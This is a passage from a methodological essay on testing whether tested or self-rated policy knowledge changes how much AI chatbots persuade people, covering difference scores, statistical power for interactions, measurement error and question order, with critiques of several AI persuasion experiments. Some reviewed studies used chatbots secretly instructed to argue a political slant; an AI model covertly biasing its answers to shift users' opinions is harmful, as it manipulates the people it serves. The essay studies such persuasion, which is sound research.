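Suppose the quiz has a reliability of 0.6, the self-rating has a reliability of 0.8, and the correlation between them is 0.4. The average reliability is 0.7, so the reliability of the difference is (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 0.5. Half of the variation in overestimation scores is therefore noise. The gap is less reliable than either measure because subtraction removes much of what the two measures share but leaves the errors in both.

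A reliable difference score would still be hard to interpret, because a large gap can come from a high self-rating, low tested knowledge, or both. Suppose a chatbot moves people with low quiz scores by 12 points and people with high scores by 7, and self-ratings have no effect. The table also includes Finn, who knows the policy well but thinks he doesn't.

| Person | Tested knowledge | Self-rated knowledge | Gap | Persuasive effect |
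|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | High | Low | Negative | 7 points |
| Anna | High | High | None | 7 points |
| Carla | Low | Low | None | 12 points |
| Ben | Low | High | Positive | 12 points |

If there are equal numbers of each type, people with a negative gap move by 7 points, people with no gap by an average of 9.5, and people with a positive gap by 12. This rise doesn't show that overestimation makes people easier to persuade, because Ben moves no further than Carla, who doesn't overestimate her knowledge.

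Jeffrey Edwards has argued since the 1990s that researchers should stop using difference scores and enter both components into the analysis. In a simple version,

outcome = *a* + *b* × self-rated knowledge + *c* × tested knowledge

Using the gap as the only predictor forces *b* and *c* to be equal in size and opposite in sign. Entering the self-rating and quiz score separately lets researchers test that assumption. In the example above, *b* would be zero, correctly indicating that self-ratings don't matter. Entering the gap alongside the quiz score helps less than it seems to, because the coefficient on the gap then equals *b*, the effect of a higher self-rating among people with the same quiz score. Readers may mistake it for an effect of the gap itself.

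Sarah Humberg and colleagues turned this into a stricter test in 2018. Researchers should conclude that overestimation matters only if self-rated and tested knowledge each have an effect when the other is held constant, and the two effects have opposite signs. If overestimation makes people easier to persuade, Ben should move further than both Carla, who has the same quiz score, and Anna, who has the same self-rating, whereas he should move less than both if it makes people harder to persuade. For persuasion, the relevant coefficients come from a regression in which self-rated and tested knowledge each interact with assignment to the chatbot.

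Testing whether calibration matters requires a more complex model. If people who judge their knowledge accurately respond differently from everyone else, then Ben and Finn, who err in opposite directions, should both differ from Anna and Carla. A straight-line model can't represent that pattern, so Edwards's full approach adds the square of each measure and their product.

An unreliable quiz can bias the results even when both measures are entered. Suppose again that only tested knowledge matters, and that the reliabilities and correlation are the same as before. The self-rating will pick up some of the knowledge that the quiz misses. As a result, the self-rating's coefficient will be a little over a third as large as the quiz's, even though self-ratings have no effect of their own. Both coefficients will have the same sign, so this error alone would not meet the criteria of Humberg and colleagues'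 test for overestimation. But it could still lead researchers to conclude wrongly that feeling informed protects people from persuasion.

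## Testing whether knowledge changes the size of a persuasion effect

To find out whether tested and self-rated knowledge moderate AI persuasion, researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot or a control group, then run a regression that lets the chatbot's effect vary with both kinds of knowledge. A study can easily have enough people to show that a chatbot changes opinions but too few to show whose opinions it changes most.

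### The regression

final opinion = *a* + *b*·T + *c*·initial opinion + *d*·K + *e*·S + *f*·(T × K) + *g*·(T × S) + error

T is 1 for people who talk to the persuasive chatbot and 0 for the control group. K is tested knowledge and S is self-rated knowledge, both in standard deviations above or below the average. Opinions are scored from 0 to 100, and higher scores are closer to the position the chatbot argues for. If that position varies between participants, researchers randomly assign one to each person in the control group so they can code everyone's answers the same way.

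- *a* is the baseline, the predicted final opinion of someone in the control group with average knowledge and an initial opinion of 0.
- *b* is the persuasive effect on someone with average tested and self-rated knowledge.
- *c* is how closely final opinions follow initial ones.
- *d* and *e* are how final opinions vary with tested and self-rated knowledge when nobody has tried to persuade people. Neither is a moderating effect.
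- *f* is how much the persuasive effect changes with each standard deviation of tested knowledge, among people with the same self-rating.
- *g* is how much it changes with each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge, among people with the same tested knowledge.

Statisticians call the last two terms *interactions*. A person's predicted persuasive effect is *b* + *f*·K + *g*·S. The table uses invented values, where *b* is 9 points and each person is one standard deviation above or below average on each measure.

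| Person | K | S | *f* = −2, *g* = +2 | *f* = +2, *g* = −2 | *f* = −2, *g* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1 | +1 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Ben | −1 | +1 | 13 | 5 | 9 |
| Carla | −1 | −1 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Finn | +1 | −1 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

If overestimation makes people more vulnerable, *g* should be positive and *f* negative, and Ben moves furthest. If overestimation protects people, the signs reverse and Ben moves least. In the last column, both kinds of knowledge protect people, so Ben moves an intermediate amount and his overestimation has no special role.

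The meaning of *b* depends on how researchers code knowledge. Suppose they enter the quiz as a raw score from 0 to 10, still measure self-ratings from the average, and get 14 for *b* and −1 for *f*. Among people with average self-ratings, the chatbot then moves those who scored 0 by 14 points and those who scored 10 by 4 points. A report that "the chatbot moved people by 14 points" would describe only those who scored 0.

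### How small a difference a study can detect

Suppose 2,000 people take part, half of them talk to the chatbot, and half of each group scores above the median on the quiz. Final opinions have a residual standard deviation of 20 points, which is the spread left after the regression accounts for initial opinions and its other terms. The estimate of the average persuasive effect compares two groups of 1,000, so its standard error is √(20²/1,000 + 20²/1,000), or 0.9 points. The estimate of how much the effect differs between the higher- and lower-scoring halves compares four groups of 500, so its standard error is √(4 × 20²/500), or 1.8 points.

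For a study to have 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, the true value has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. This study can therefore reliably detect an average effect of 2.5 points, but a difference between the high-scoring and low-scoring halves only if it is at least about 5 points. If high scorers move by 8 points and low scorers by 10, the study will miss the difference about four times in five.

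In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers an interaction half as large as the average effect. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the average effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction as reliably takes sixteen times as many people. With the same residual standard deviation, 784 people are enough to detect an average effect of 4 points, but if low scorers move by 5 points and high scorers by 3, detecting the difference takes 12,544.

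Gelman also calculates that a study with 80 percent power for the average effect has only 10 percent power for an interaction half that size. When such a study finds a significant interaction, its estimate is on average more than three times too large. A small study reporting that knowledge greatly changes the size of a persuasion effect is therefore weak evidence, even if it was otherwise done correctly.

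The factor of sixteen depends on the pattern of effects. In a 2023 follow-up, Gelman notes that four times the sample is enough if one group moves three times as far as the other, and that no extra people are needed if one group doesn't move at all. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types of interaction by their shape and size. Knowledge probably weakens persuasion only partly, and partial weakening takes large samples to detect. In an example from the research methods blog Data Colada, a two-group study with 100 people would need 800 people in four groups to test a moderator that removes 70 percent of the effect.

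Large average effects help AI persuasion researchers. If the average effect is 9.4 points, as in the *Science* experiments, a study would need about 140 people to detect it and about 2,300 to detect a difference half as large. A study with 76,977 participants, the number of responses that Hackenburg and colleagues collected, could detect a difference of about 0.8 points if it divided them evenly. But a study with a few thousand participants would be too small to detect a difference of 2 points, which seems at least as plausible as one of 5.

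The assumed residual standard deviation of 20 is reasonable. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reran six survey experiments with 13,163 Americans and varied whether people gave their opinion beforehand. In the three experiments that compared separate groups, the residual spread on a 100-point scale was about 25 to 30 points when people hadn't given their opinion beforehand and 13 to 21 points when they had. The treatments were short messages, and answers may well vary more after a long conversation.

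Researchers can also gain statistical power by using full quiz scores instead of splitting people at the median. If scores follow a bell curve and the persuasive effect changes steadily with knowledge, a median split loses as much information as discarding over a third of the participants. With full scores, the study of 2,000 could detect a difference between the halves of about 4 points instead of 5.

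Another common mistake is to test each half separately. Suppose the chatbot moves low scorers by 3 points, which is significant, and high scorers by 2 points, which isn't. Researchers might conclude that the chatbot persuades only people who know little. But the difference is 1 point with a standard error of 1.8, so the effect could easily be the same size in both halves. Data Colada lists this error among the reasons so many small studies appear to find interactions.

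According to Data Colada, an even more likely reason is that researchers try many moderators or dividing lines until one gives a significant result. If a team tests 14 characteristics that make no difference, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will look significant. A review of research practice, *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025), concludes that many reported differences between groups have turned out to be false, exaggerated or impossible to replicate.

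### Why a poor measure can hide a real difference

These calculations assume that researchers measure knowledge perfectly, but short quizzes are noisy. Some people who know little guess well and land in the upper half, while some who know a lot misread a question and land in the lower half. This makes the observed difference in persuasion between the halves smaller than the true one. If knowledge and errors both follow bell curves, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by the square root of the quiz's reliability. The table shows the observed difference when the true difference is 5 points.

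| Reliability of the quiz | Difference researchers would see on average | Power with 2,000 people | People needed for 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0 points | 80% | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 points | 71% | 2,500 |
| 0.6 | 3.9 points | 58% | 3,300 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 points | 42% | 5,000 |

A three-question quiz can easily have a reliability of 0.6 or less. At 0.6, a study of 2,000 people has the same power as a study of 1,200 people with a perfectly reliable quiz. Adding questions is usually cheaper than recruiting thousands more participants.

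A result of "no significant moderation" is hard to interpret without knowing how good the knowledge measure was and how wide the confidence interval is. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tests whether claims that ChatGPT is politically biased make it less persuasive. It found no evidence that self-rated topic knowledge or trust in AI changed the effect of those claims. This null result applies to self-rated knowledge and the effect of a warning, not to tested knowledge. Interpreting it also requires knowing how large a difference the study could have detected.

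Suppose the estimated persuasion effect in the study of 2,000 differs by 1 point between the knowledge halves. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.5 to 4.5, so the result is consistent with no difference or a fairly large one. To conclude that knowledge barely matters, researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would be important, then check that the interval excludes differences of that size.

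### Drift that looks like persuasion

Without a control group, regression to the mean can look like persuasion. It can also create a false moderating effect if some people's answers are less stable than others'.

Suppose opinions on the carbon tax average 50, and a chatbot argues against people whose first answers averaged 80. Among high scorers on the quiz, the correlation between first and second answers is 0.9, so their average would fall to 77 without persuasion. Low scorers have thought less about the tax and their correlation is 0.7, so their average would fall to 71. If the chatbot lowers both averages by another 8 points, the total drop is 11 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers. Researchers without a control group would conclude that knowledge protects people from persuasion, although the chatbot had the same effect on both groups.

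Orchinik and Rand acknowledge a similar limit in their study of AI warnings. The model argued against people's initial opinions unless those were near the middle, and the opinions of people who saw no warning changed by about 8.4 points. Orchinik and Rand say this change isn't a clean estimate of persuasion, because the model's side depended on where people started. Their estimate of the warning's effect doesn't have this problem, since any drift unrelated to persuasion would have been equal with and without a warning. But every group talked to the persuasive model, so their data don't provide a clean test of whether the chatbot persuaded some kinds of people more than others.

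For studying knowledge, it also seems better to have the control group talk to an AI about a neutral topic than watch an unrelated video, because people who dislike typing may quit a conversation but not a video. If those people also tend to know less, the treatment and control groups will no longer be comparable among low scorers on the quiz. Hackenburg and colleagues used a neutral conversation in their experiments on political action, while Chen and colleagues used an unrelated video or, for some participants on the minimum wage, a blank page. Dropout can differ between groups even when everyone has a conversation. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9 percent of people without a warning left after assignment, compared with 11.6 percent of those who received the most detailed warning, although the difference was not statistically significant.

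### Other explanations for a moderating effect

Random assignment makes the chatbot and control groups comparable, but people's knowledge of carbon taxes isn't randomly assigned. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (Bansak, 2021) defines *causal moderation* as a case in which changing the moderator would change the treatment's effect. Comparing subgroups generally doesn't estimate this correctly when the moderator isn't randomised. Such comparisons can still identify who is easiest to persuade, which may be all an election regulator needs to know, but they generally can't show whether teaching people about the policy would protect them.

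Initial opinion is the most mechanical alternative explanation, because the scale limits how far people can move. Someone who already rates the chatbot's position at 95 can move at most 5 points towards it. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone a fifth of the way towards its end of the scale. Anna starts at 70 and moves 6 points, while Carla starts at 40 and moves 12. Anna looks more resistant only because she had less room to move. Researchers can deal with this by choosing the chatbot's side at random and adding an interaction between treatment and initial opinion. The knowledge interactions then measure differences between people with the same initial opinion. However, if Anna likes the tax because of what she knows about it, this adjustment also removes one way her knowledge affects how far she moves.

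Education, attitude strength and trust in AI are harder to separate from knowledge. For example, Orchinik and Rand cite earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by it. If people who rate their policy knowledge highly also tend to distrust chatbots, distrust could explain any smaller persuasion effect among them.

Adding education to the regression as an ordinary control only accounts for educated people having different opinions. To account for them being easier or harder to persuade, researchers have to add the interaction between treatment and education. The same goes for the other characteristics. Some of these adjustments, however, could remove the effect that *g* is supposed to measure. Certainty about an opinion, for example, may result from feeling informed, so it makes sense to report the results with and without adjusting for it.

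### When to measure knowledge

If researchers give the quiz after the conversation, the chatbot may already have taught people some of the answers. High scorers in the control group are then people who already knew the policy, while high scorers in the chatbot group also include people who paid close attention to the chatbot. Comparing these high scorers is therefore not a fair test of the chatbot's effect.

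Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show how badly dividing people by something measured after the treatment can distort results. They had about 1,200 Americans read a short biography of a Colorado judge. For half of them, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This reduced support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Montgomery and colleagues then divided people by how close they felt to the judge's ideology, using a question asked after the biography. The mention of Trump appeared to increase support by 0.26 points among people who felt close to her ideology and to reduce it by 0.46 points among the rest.

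The increase came from comparing different kinds of people. The mention of Trump made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading it. Montgomery and colleagues also reviewed 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, researchers controlled for something that the treatment could have changed, or used it to divide people into groups or drop them from the analysis.

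Measuring knowledge first avoids this bias, but a quiz, like an explanation task, might change how people respond to the chatbot. Political scientists call this *priming*. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, show that without assuming a limit on priming, researchers who measure the moderator first can't determine even the direction of the interaction. That is a worst case, and results from experiments designed to detect priming suggest that it is usually small.

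In *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, Albertson and Jessee (2022) chose a case where priming seemed likely. They asked 1,590 people about spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", and put questions about racial resentment before or after the spending question. The effect of the wording was about 15 percent smaller when the resentment questions came after the spending question. That difference is well within the range of chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect of placement. Blackwell and colleagues describe several experiments by Sheagley and Clifford that gave similar results whether people answered the moderator questions just before the treatment or in an earlier survey. *Where to place sensitive questions*, on measures of prejudice, also found that placement made little difference and suggests putting these measures before the treatment.

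None of these studies used a knowledge quiz, which can make people feel ignorant in a way that attitude questions don't. The blog post *Why Question Order Matters* (2010) describes an experiment by Dominic Lasorsa in which people reported less interest in politics after answering political knowledge questions. In *Do Citizens Know What They Don't Know?*, Bergeron-Boutin and Chassé randomly varied whether Americans rated their political knowledge before or after a ten-question quiz. Among the 543 attentive respondents, ratings averaged 6.83 out of 10 when given before the quiz and 6.47 when given after it. Quiz scores were about the same in either order.

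The drop was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but it was larger among people who did well on the quiz. Ratings were 0.73 points lower after the quiz among people who got five or six answers right, and only 0.13 points lower among those who got four or fewer right. Putting the quiz first could therefore change who counts as overestimating their knowledge. Asking for the self-rating first is safer, since this doesn't seem to affect quiz scores. One weakness of the study is that more than half of respondents said they had looked up information during the survey, although the question didn't specifically mention the quiz.

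Jordan and colleagues found that asking for an initial opinion reduced treatment effects by about 20 percent on average, perhaps because people want to appear consistent. In their experiments with separate groups, however, it also cut standard errors by 31 to 48 percent. A 40 percent cut improves precision as much as nearly tripling the sample, so asking is usually worthwhile. In research on knowledge, though, well-informed people may remember their first answer better and stick to it, which would look like resistance to the chatbot.

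### A model study

The following design uses one policy, such as the carbon tax, and 10,000 people who complete both parts.

1. In the first survey, participants give their opinion of the tax and say how important the issue is to them. They also report their education and trust in AI. They then rate their understanding of the tax on three questions and take a timed quiz of 12 questions about it, after promising not to look anything up.
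2. A randomly chosen 1,000 people skip the self-ratings and quiz in the first survey and answer them at the very end of the study.
3. A few days later, participants give their opinion again, which serves as the initial opinion in the regression. The software then randomly assigns half of them to a chatbot that argues for or against the tax, with the side chosen at random. The other half have an equally long conversation with the same chatbot about a neutral topic.
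4. Everyone gives a final opinion immediately after the conversation.

People who drop out between the surveys leave before random assignment, so their absence makes the sample less representative but doesn't bias the comparison between the chatbot and control groups. The gap between surveys also gives any priming time to fade. To check whether it does, 1,000 people answer the knowledge questions last. The study will probably detect a difference of about 4 points between the chatbot's average effect on them and its effect on everyone else, but it would miss a small priming effect.

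The study tests moderation on the other 9,000 people. Suppose the first pattern in the earlier table is true, so Ben moves by 13 points and Anna and Carla each move by 9. If the quiz has a reliability of 0.7, the self-rating has a reliability of 0.8 and the two correlate at 0.4, the true interactions of −2 and +2 will appear as about −1.3 and +1.4. They shrink this much because each noisy measure also picks up some of the other's opposite effect. With a residual standard deviation of 20, the study has a little over 80 percent power to detect each interaction and about 72 percent power to detect both.

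The researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. Their main regression is the one at the start of this section, with full scores instead of halves and an added interaction between treatment and initial opinion. Following the test by Humberg and colleagues, they require *f* and *g* to have opposite signs and both confidence intervals to exclude zero before concluding that overestimation matters. A second regression adds the interactions of treatment with issue importance, education and trust in AI, and a third corrects for the unreliability of the quiz and self-ratings. If an interaction in the main regression is estimated to be zero, its confidence interval will extend about 0.9 points either way, so the researchers could rule out a change in the persuasive effect of more than about 1 point per standard deviation of the measured score.

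## AI persuasion experiments that divided participants by knowledge

At least five experiments since 2024 have compared how people with different levels of knowledge respond to an AI that argues with them or has a political slant. None of them reports how the persuasive effect varies with scores on a policy quiz. Most rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge, either of the topic or of AI, and one uses political interest and news habits as stand-ins. The results are therefore mainly about people who feel informed, whether or not they are.

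### Self-rated knowledge of the topic

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison gave Americans pairs of statements on six economic topics. In each pair, one statement reflected the consensus among academic economists and the other a common misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants chose the statement closer to their own view, then rated from 0 to 4 how strongly they agreed with it and how much they knew about the topic. The software picked a topic on which the participant at least moderately agreed with the misconception, and GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

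Some of the 2,144 participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest one. The null result mentioned earlier comes from testing whether self-rated knowledge changed how much the warning reduced persuasion, not whether it changed how much the chatbot persuaded people. Suppose the chatbot lowered agreement by 0.8 points among people who felt informed and by 1.6 points among everyone else, and the warning reduced both effects by 0.3 points. The analysis would still give a null result, because the warning's effect was the same in both groups.

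The study could also have missed a fairly large difference in how well the warning worked between participants who claimed to know their topic and those who did not. The strongest warning had an estimated effect of 0.34 points, with a standard error of 0.086. If half of the participants claimed to know their topic, the standard error of the difference between the halves would be about 0.17, and the confidence interval would extend about 0.34 points either way. The study would usually not detect a difference even if the warning worked twice as well in one half as in the other.

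In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest version of the warning wrote more and argued back more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. This suggests that the warning worked by prompting counterarguments. If so, it should be most useful to people who know enough about the topic to make them. The null result is only weak evidence against this idea, because a single self-rating may be a poor measure of that knowledge.

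Everyone in the study had endorsed a statement that economists generally reject, so people who claimed to know a lot about the topic look like Ben, and those who claimed to know little look like Carla. This reading is more convincing than one that compares a self-rating on taxes with a civics score, because the self-rating and the wrong answer are about the same topic.

But endorsing one misconception is weak evidence of low tested knowledge. Of the 2,414 people in the initial pool, 93 percent held at least one of the six misconceptions, so requiring one excluded few people. Someone guessing between two statements would also pick the misconception half the time, although requiring at least moderate agreement probably removed some guessers.

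The answer key is a bigger problem, because it marks people wrong for agreeing with statements that are partly value judgements. The claim that tax cuts pay for themselves is mostly factual, and a person who endorses it while claiming to know the subject well probably does overestimate their knowledge. But the statement that the federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household must, is partly a judgement about what governments ought to do, and the statement on trade calls deficits "bad". A person can know the economists' case on both topics and still reject it. Some participants who appear to overestimate their knowledge may therefore be well informed and hold a minority view.

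Researchers could still learn more about overestimation from the data than the published analysis shows. Participants answered all six questions and rated their knowledge of all six topics, so counting each person's answers that match the consensus would give a crude test score to compare with their self-ratings. Among participants who saw no warning, researchers could then compare how much people with the same score but different self-ratings changed their views.

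Even that comparison would have a weakness, because every group talked to the chatbot. If people who feel informed give steadier answers, they could look harder to persuade just because their answers drift less. Everyone also chose the wrong statement on the topic they discussed, so the study can compare Ben with Carla but has no clear equivalent of Anna.

### Self-rated expertise and investment advice

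Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, studied investment advice rather than policy opinions, and compared how far AI shifted the views of people with different levels of self-rated knowledge. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. GPT-5.4 then argued for a particular ranking, and participants ranked the companies again. The researchers chose companies with no obvious winner, and participants' initial rankings included all six possible orders.

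To measure influence, the researchers added up how many places each company in a participant's ranking was from its position in the AI's ranking. With three companies, the total can only be 0, 2 or 4. A participant who starts at 4 and ends at 2 has moved 2 points towards the AI's ranking.

Every participant talked to the AI, so there was no ordinary control group. But the software rotated the AI's ranking of the companies through all six orders, regardless of how participants had ranked them. If participants changed their rankings for reasons unrelated to the AI, their moves towards and away from its ranking would cancel out on average. Average movement towards the AI's ranking is therefore a fair measure of its influence. The share of participants who changed their ranking is a worse measure, because it counts changes in any direction.

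Participants described their investment experience as beginner, intermediate, advanced or expert. The table compares the first two groups with the last two. The final column gives p-values corrected for the number of outcomes Rahman and colleagues tested.

| Outcome | Beginner or intermediate (152 people) | Advanced or expert (88 people) | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the AI's ranking | 1.40 | 0.96 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
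| Changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% | 0.046 | 0.184 |
| Shift in willingness to invest, towards the AI's top choice and away from its bottom one | 31.7 | 20.3 | 0.021 | 0.123 |
| Gain in confidence, on a 100-point scale | 8.8 | 4.0 | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| Feeling influenced by the AI, from 1 to 7 | 5.14 | 4.29 | Under 0.001 | 0.006 |

People who rated their own knowledge lower shifted almost 50% more than people who rated it higher. This difference would be important if it held up, but it wasn't statistically significant after correction, and the analysis was exploratory. The first three outcomes all point the same way, but they are closely related measures of the same decision, so a chance difference in one would tend to appear in the others.

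Starting positions could also explain part of the gap. Across the whole sample, people who began further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, with a correlation of 0.40. Random rotation makes the two expertise groups start equally far from it on average, but one group had only 88 people, so their starting distances could easily differ by chance.

The two differences that remain significant after correction are harder to interpret as persuasion. People who call themselves experts may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot influenced them. Beginners may gain more confidence only because they start with less.

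If the difference in movement is real, a simple explanation is that people who felt experienced moved less because they gave more weight to their own first ranking. The Bayesian account predicts this whether or not their confidence is justified. Distrust of the AI probably doesn't explain the difference, because people with higher self-ratings scored the AI higher for honesty and ethics than people with lower self-ratings did (averages of 5.46 and 4.75 on a scale from 0 to 7). They also probably didn't move less because they caught the AI in mistakes, since it argued from company information that participants could see, and no ranking was objectively right.

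Some participants talked to a version of the AI that tied its arguments to their job, income, age and values. With this tailoring, 59.2 percent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent without it. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable evidence that tailoring worked better on people who rated their own expertise lower.

No participant took a financial knowledge quiz, so the group with higher self-rated knowledge could contain both skilled investors and people who overrate themselves. That group included only nine self-described experts, and the study excluded anyone who had never invested. People also often have political reasons for their position on a carbon tax, unlike their opinion of a stock, and this difference could make self-rated knowledge matter more or less.

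### People who say they know nothing about the topic

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose obscure policies for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. These included covenant marriage, a marriage licence that requires counselling beforehand and makes divorce harder, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking. The participants, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States, talked to GPT-3.5, which had been secretly instructed to answer as a radical left Democrat, a radical right Republican or a neutral citizen.

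Participants led the conversation, unlike in most persuasion experiments. About 81 percent opened by asking what the topic was. This resembles how people use chatbots outside a study, and it meant the chatbot often supplied both the facts and the slant.

Beforehand, participants said whether they had never heard of the topic or had no knowledge, some knowledge or a lot. Depending on party and topic type, 53 to 75 percent reported no prior knowledge. Fisher and colleagues repeated their main analysis with only these participants. The table shows how much the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger conservative shift, compared with the neutral one. A value of 1 means no effect.

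| Participants and type of topic | Everyone | People who reported no prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, topics conservatives usually support | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Democrats, topics liberals usually support | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Republicans, topics conservatives usually support | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Republicans, topics liberals usually support | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The two values in the third row are statistically indistinguishable from no effect, perhaps because Republicans already agreed with the chatbot. The other rows show that a slanted chatbot can sway people who say they know nothing about a policy, but not whether such people are easier or harder to sway than others.

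Testing whether knowledge changed the chatbots' effect would require comparing participants who reported no knowledge with those who reported some. The "everyone" column includes the people in the last column, who reported no knowledge and usually make up most of the sample, so the two columns would look similar even if the remaining participants responded quite differently. Among Democrats discussing topics that liberals support, only about 37 people reported any knowledge, and the study had divided them among three chatbots.

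Prior knowledge also affected how the study recorded opinion change. Before the conversation, participants could answer "I Don't Know Enough to Say", which counted as the middle of the scale, but afterwards they had to take a side. Anyone who had chosen that answer would therefore appear to change their opinion whatever the chatbot said. Comparing the biased chatbots with the neutral one corrects for this on average, but a simple before-and-after comparison of people with and without prior knowledge would be misleading.

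### Knowledge of AI

Fisher and colleagues also asked participants how much they knew about AI models compared with the general public. The four options ranged from "I don't know anything about them" to "I know a lot", and the researchers combined them into "more" and "less" knowledgeable groups. The more knowledgeable group had 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans. The researchers report some evidence that AI knowledge reduced the effect of the chatbot's bias, mainly from Democrats discussing topics that conservatives support.

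The regression behind this claim can't support it because it has a term for AI knowledge but no interaction between AI knowledge and the type of chatbot. In the regression from the previous section, *d* and *e* are standalone terms, while *f* and *g* are interactions. The table shows the summed estimates for these Democrats, in log odds. Positive numbers mean a more conservative shift than among people with less AI knowledge who talked to the neutral chatbot, and negative numbers mean a more liberal one.

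| Chatbot | Less AI knowledge | More AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | −0.88 | −1.67 |
| Neutral | 0 | −0.79 |
| Conservative | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| **Difference between conservative and liberal** | **1.91** | **1.91** |

The regression has no interaction term, so it assumes that the chatbot affects both groups equally. Switching from the liberal to the conservative chatbot therefore makes the same difference in both columns. The estimate of −0.79 means that Democrats who claimed more AI knowledge shifted in a more liberal direction than Democrats who claimed less, whichever chatbot they talked to. After talking to the liberal chatbot, they moved further towards its position.

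The result is weak evidence even for a general difference between the groups. The same term was not significant for Democrats on the other type of topic or for Republicans on either type. In a second task, participants divided a city budget between four services, and AI knowledge was not significantly related to changes to their allocations at the 5 percent level in any of the eight tests. One significant result in twelve is close to what chance would produce. Democrats who claimed more AI knowledge were also about six years younger on average, and Republicans who did so were more educated and mostly men.

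Another problem is that participants rated their AI knowledge after both tasks. Noticing the chatbot's slant might have made some of them feel more knowledgeable about AI, so the ratings could partly reflect how people responded to the chatbot. Montgomery and colleagues warned about this kind of distortion.

After the conversation, participants also said whether they thought the AI was biased. This question had a right answer, so it was closer to a test than the self-ratings were, although it tested judgement of a chatbot rather than knowledge of a policy. About 54 percent of participants who talked to a biased chatbot recognised the bias. Fisher and colleagues found that correct recognition was unrelated to opinion change, but this analysis has the same two weaknesses: it lacks an interaction term, and the conversation could have affected the answers.

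Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, report that more AI knowledge can go with larger shifts in attitude. In their study, 813 people in China discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3 and instructed to act as an expert on the subject. One group talked to a generic version, and the other three talked to versions that had information about their demographics, their views on the food's risks, or both. Attitudes towards the food improved in all four groups.

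Before the conversation, Xi and colleagues measured AI literacy, in which they included both knowledge of AI and experience with it. Among people who had negative views of the food's risks, attitudes improved more in those with more AI knowledge and less in those with more AI experience. A single combined literacy score could have hidden both patterns. "AI knowledge" can mean a quiz score or a self-rating, so the result should not count as evidence about either one specifically.

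A plausible but speculative explanation for the split is that people who understand how language models work expect them to be reliable on a well-documented scientific subject, while people who use them often have seen them make mistakes. Gains were also smaller among people who trusted science more, which is hard to explain because the chatbot could draw on scientific evidence that the food is safe. Perhaps people who trust science and still worry about the food have already heard the evidence and found it unconvincing.

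Every group in this study talked to the chatbot, so drift in participants' answers could explain part of the AI knowledge result if people with more AI knowledge gave less stable answers. The study also provides little evidence about people with less schooling, because 94 percent of participants had some college education.

The American and Chinese studies mostly don't conflict on whether AI knowledge protects people, because the American study never tested that. The Chinese result is better evidence on moderation, but it concerns one subgroup, one topic and a chatbot that argued for the scientific consensus. Someone who knows a lot about AI might be receptive to a chatbot on food safety but suspicious of one that argues about a carbon tax.

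Tested AI knowledge may also relate to persuasion differently than self-rated AI knowledge does. The two hardly correlated in the studies that *Beyond AI Literacy* pooled, so the people Fisher and colleagues labelled more knowledgeable may have known little more than the rest. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people who scored lower on tests of AI literacy were more receptive to AI, partly because AI seemed more magical to them. They studied willingness to use AI, not opinion change. People who are keen to use a chatbot may also accept its arguments more readily, but establishing that would require a persuasion experiment.

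### Political interest and news habits

The experiment in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was the best designed of these for testing moderation, but it measured political interest and breadth of news consumption instead of knowledge. Its 1,523 American participants each considered one proposal on gun control, one on immigration, one on policing and one on taxes. For each topic, the software randomly assigned them to a three-minute conversation with an AI or to no conversation. They then supported or opposed the proposal.

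The researchers instructed some of the AIs to argue for the conservative or the liberal side. They gave others no such instructions but chose them because their survey answers leaned one way. A neutral AI presented both sides. The software randomised the direction of the argument and some people had no conversation, so drift in people's opinions can't explain the results.

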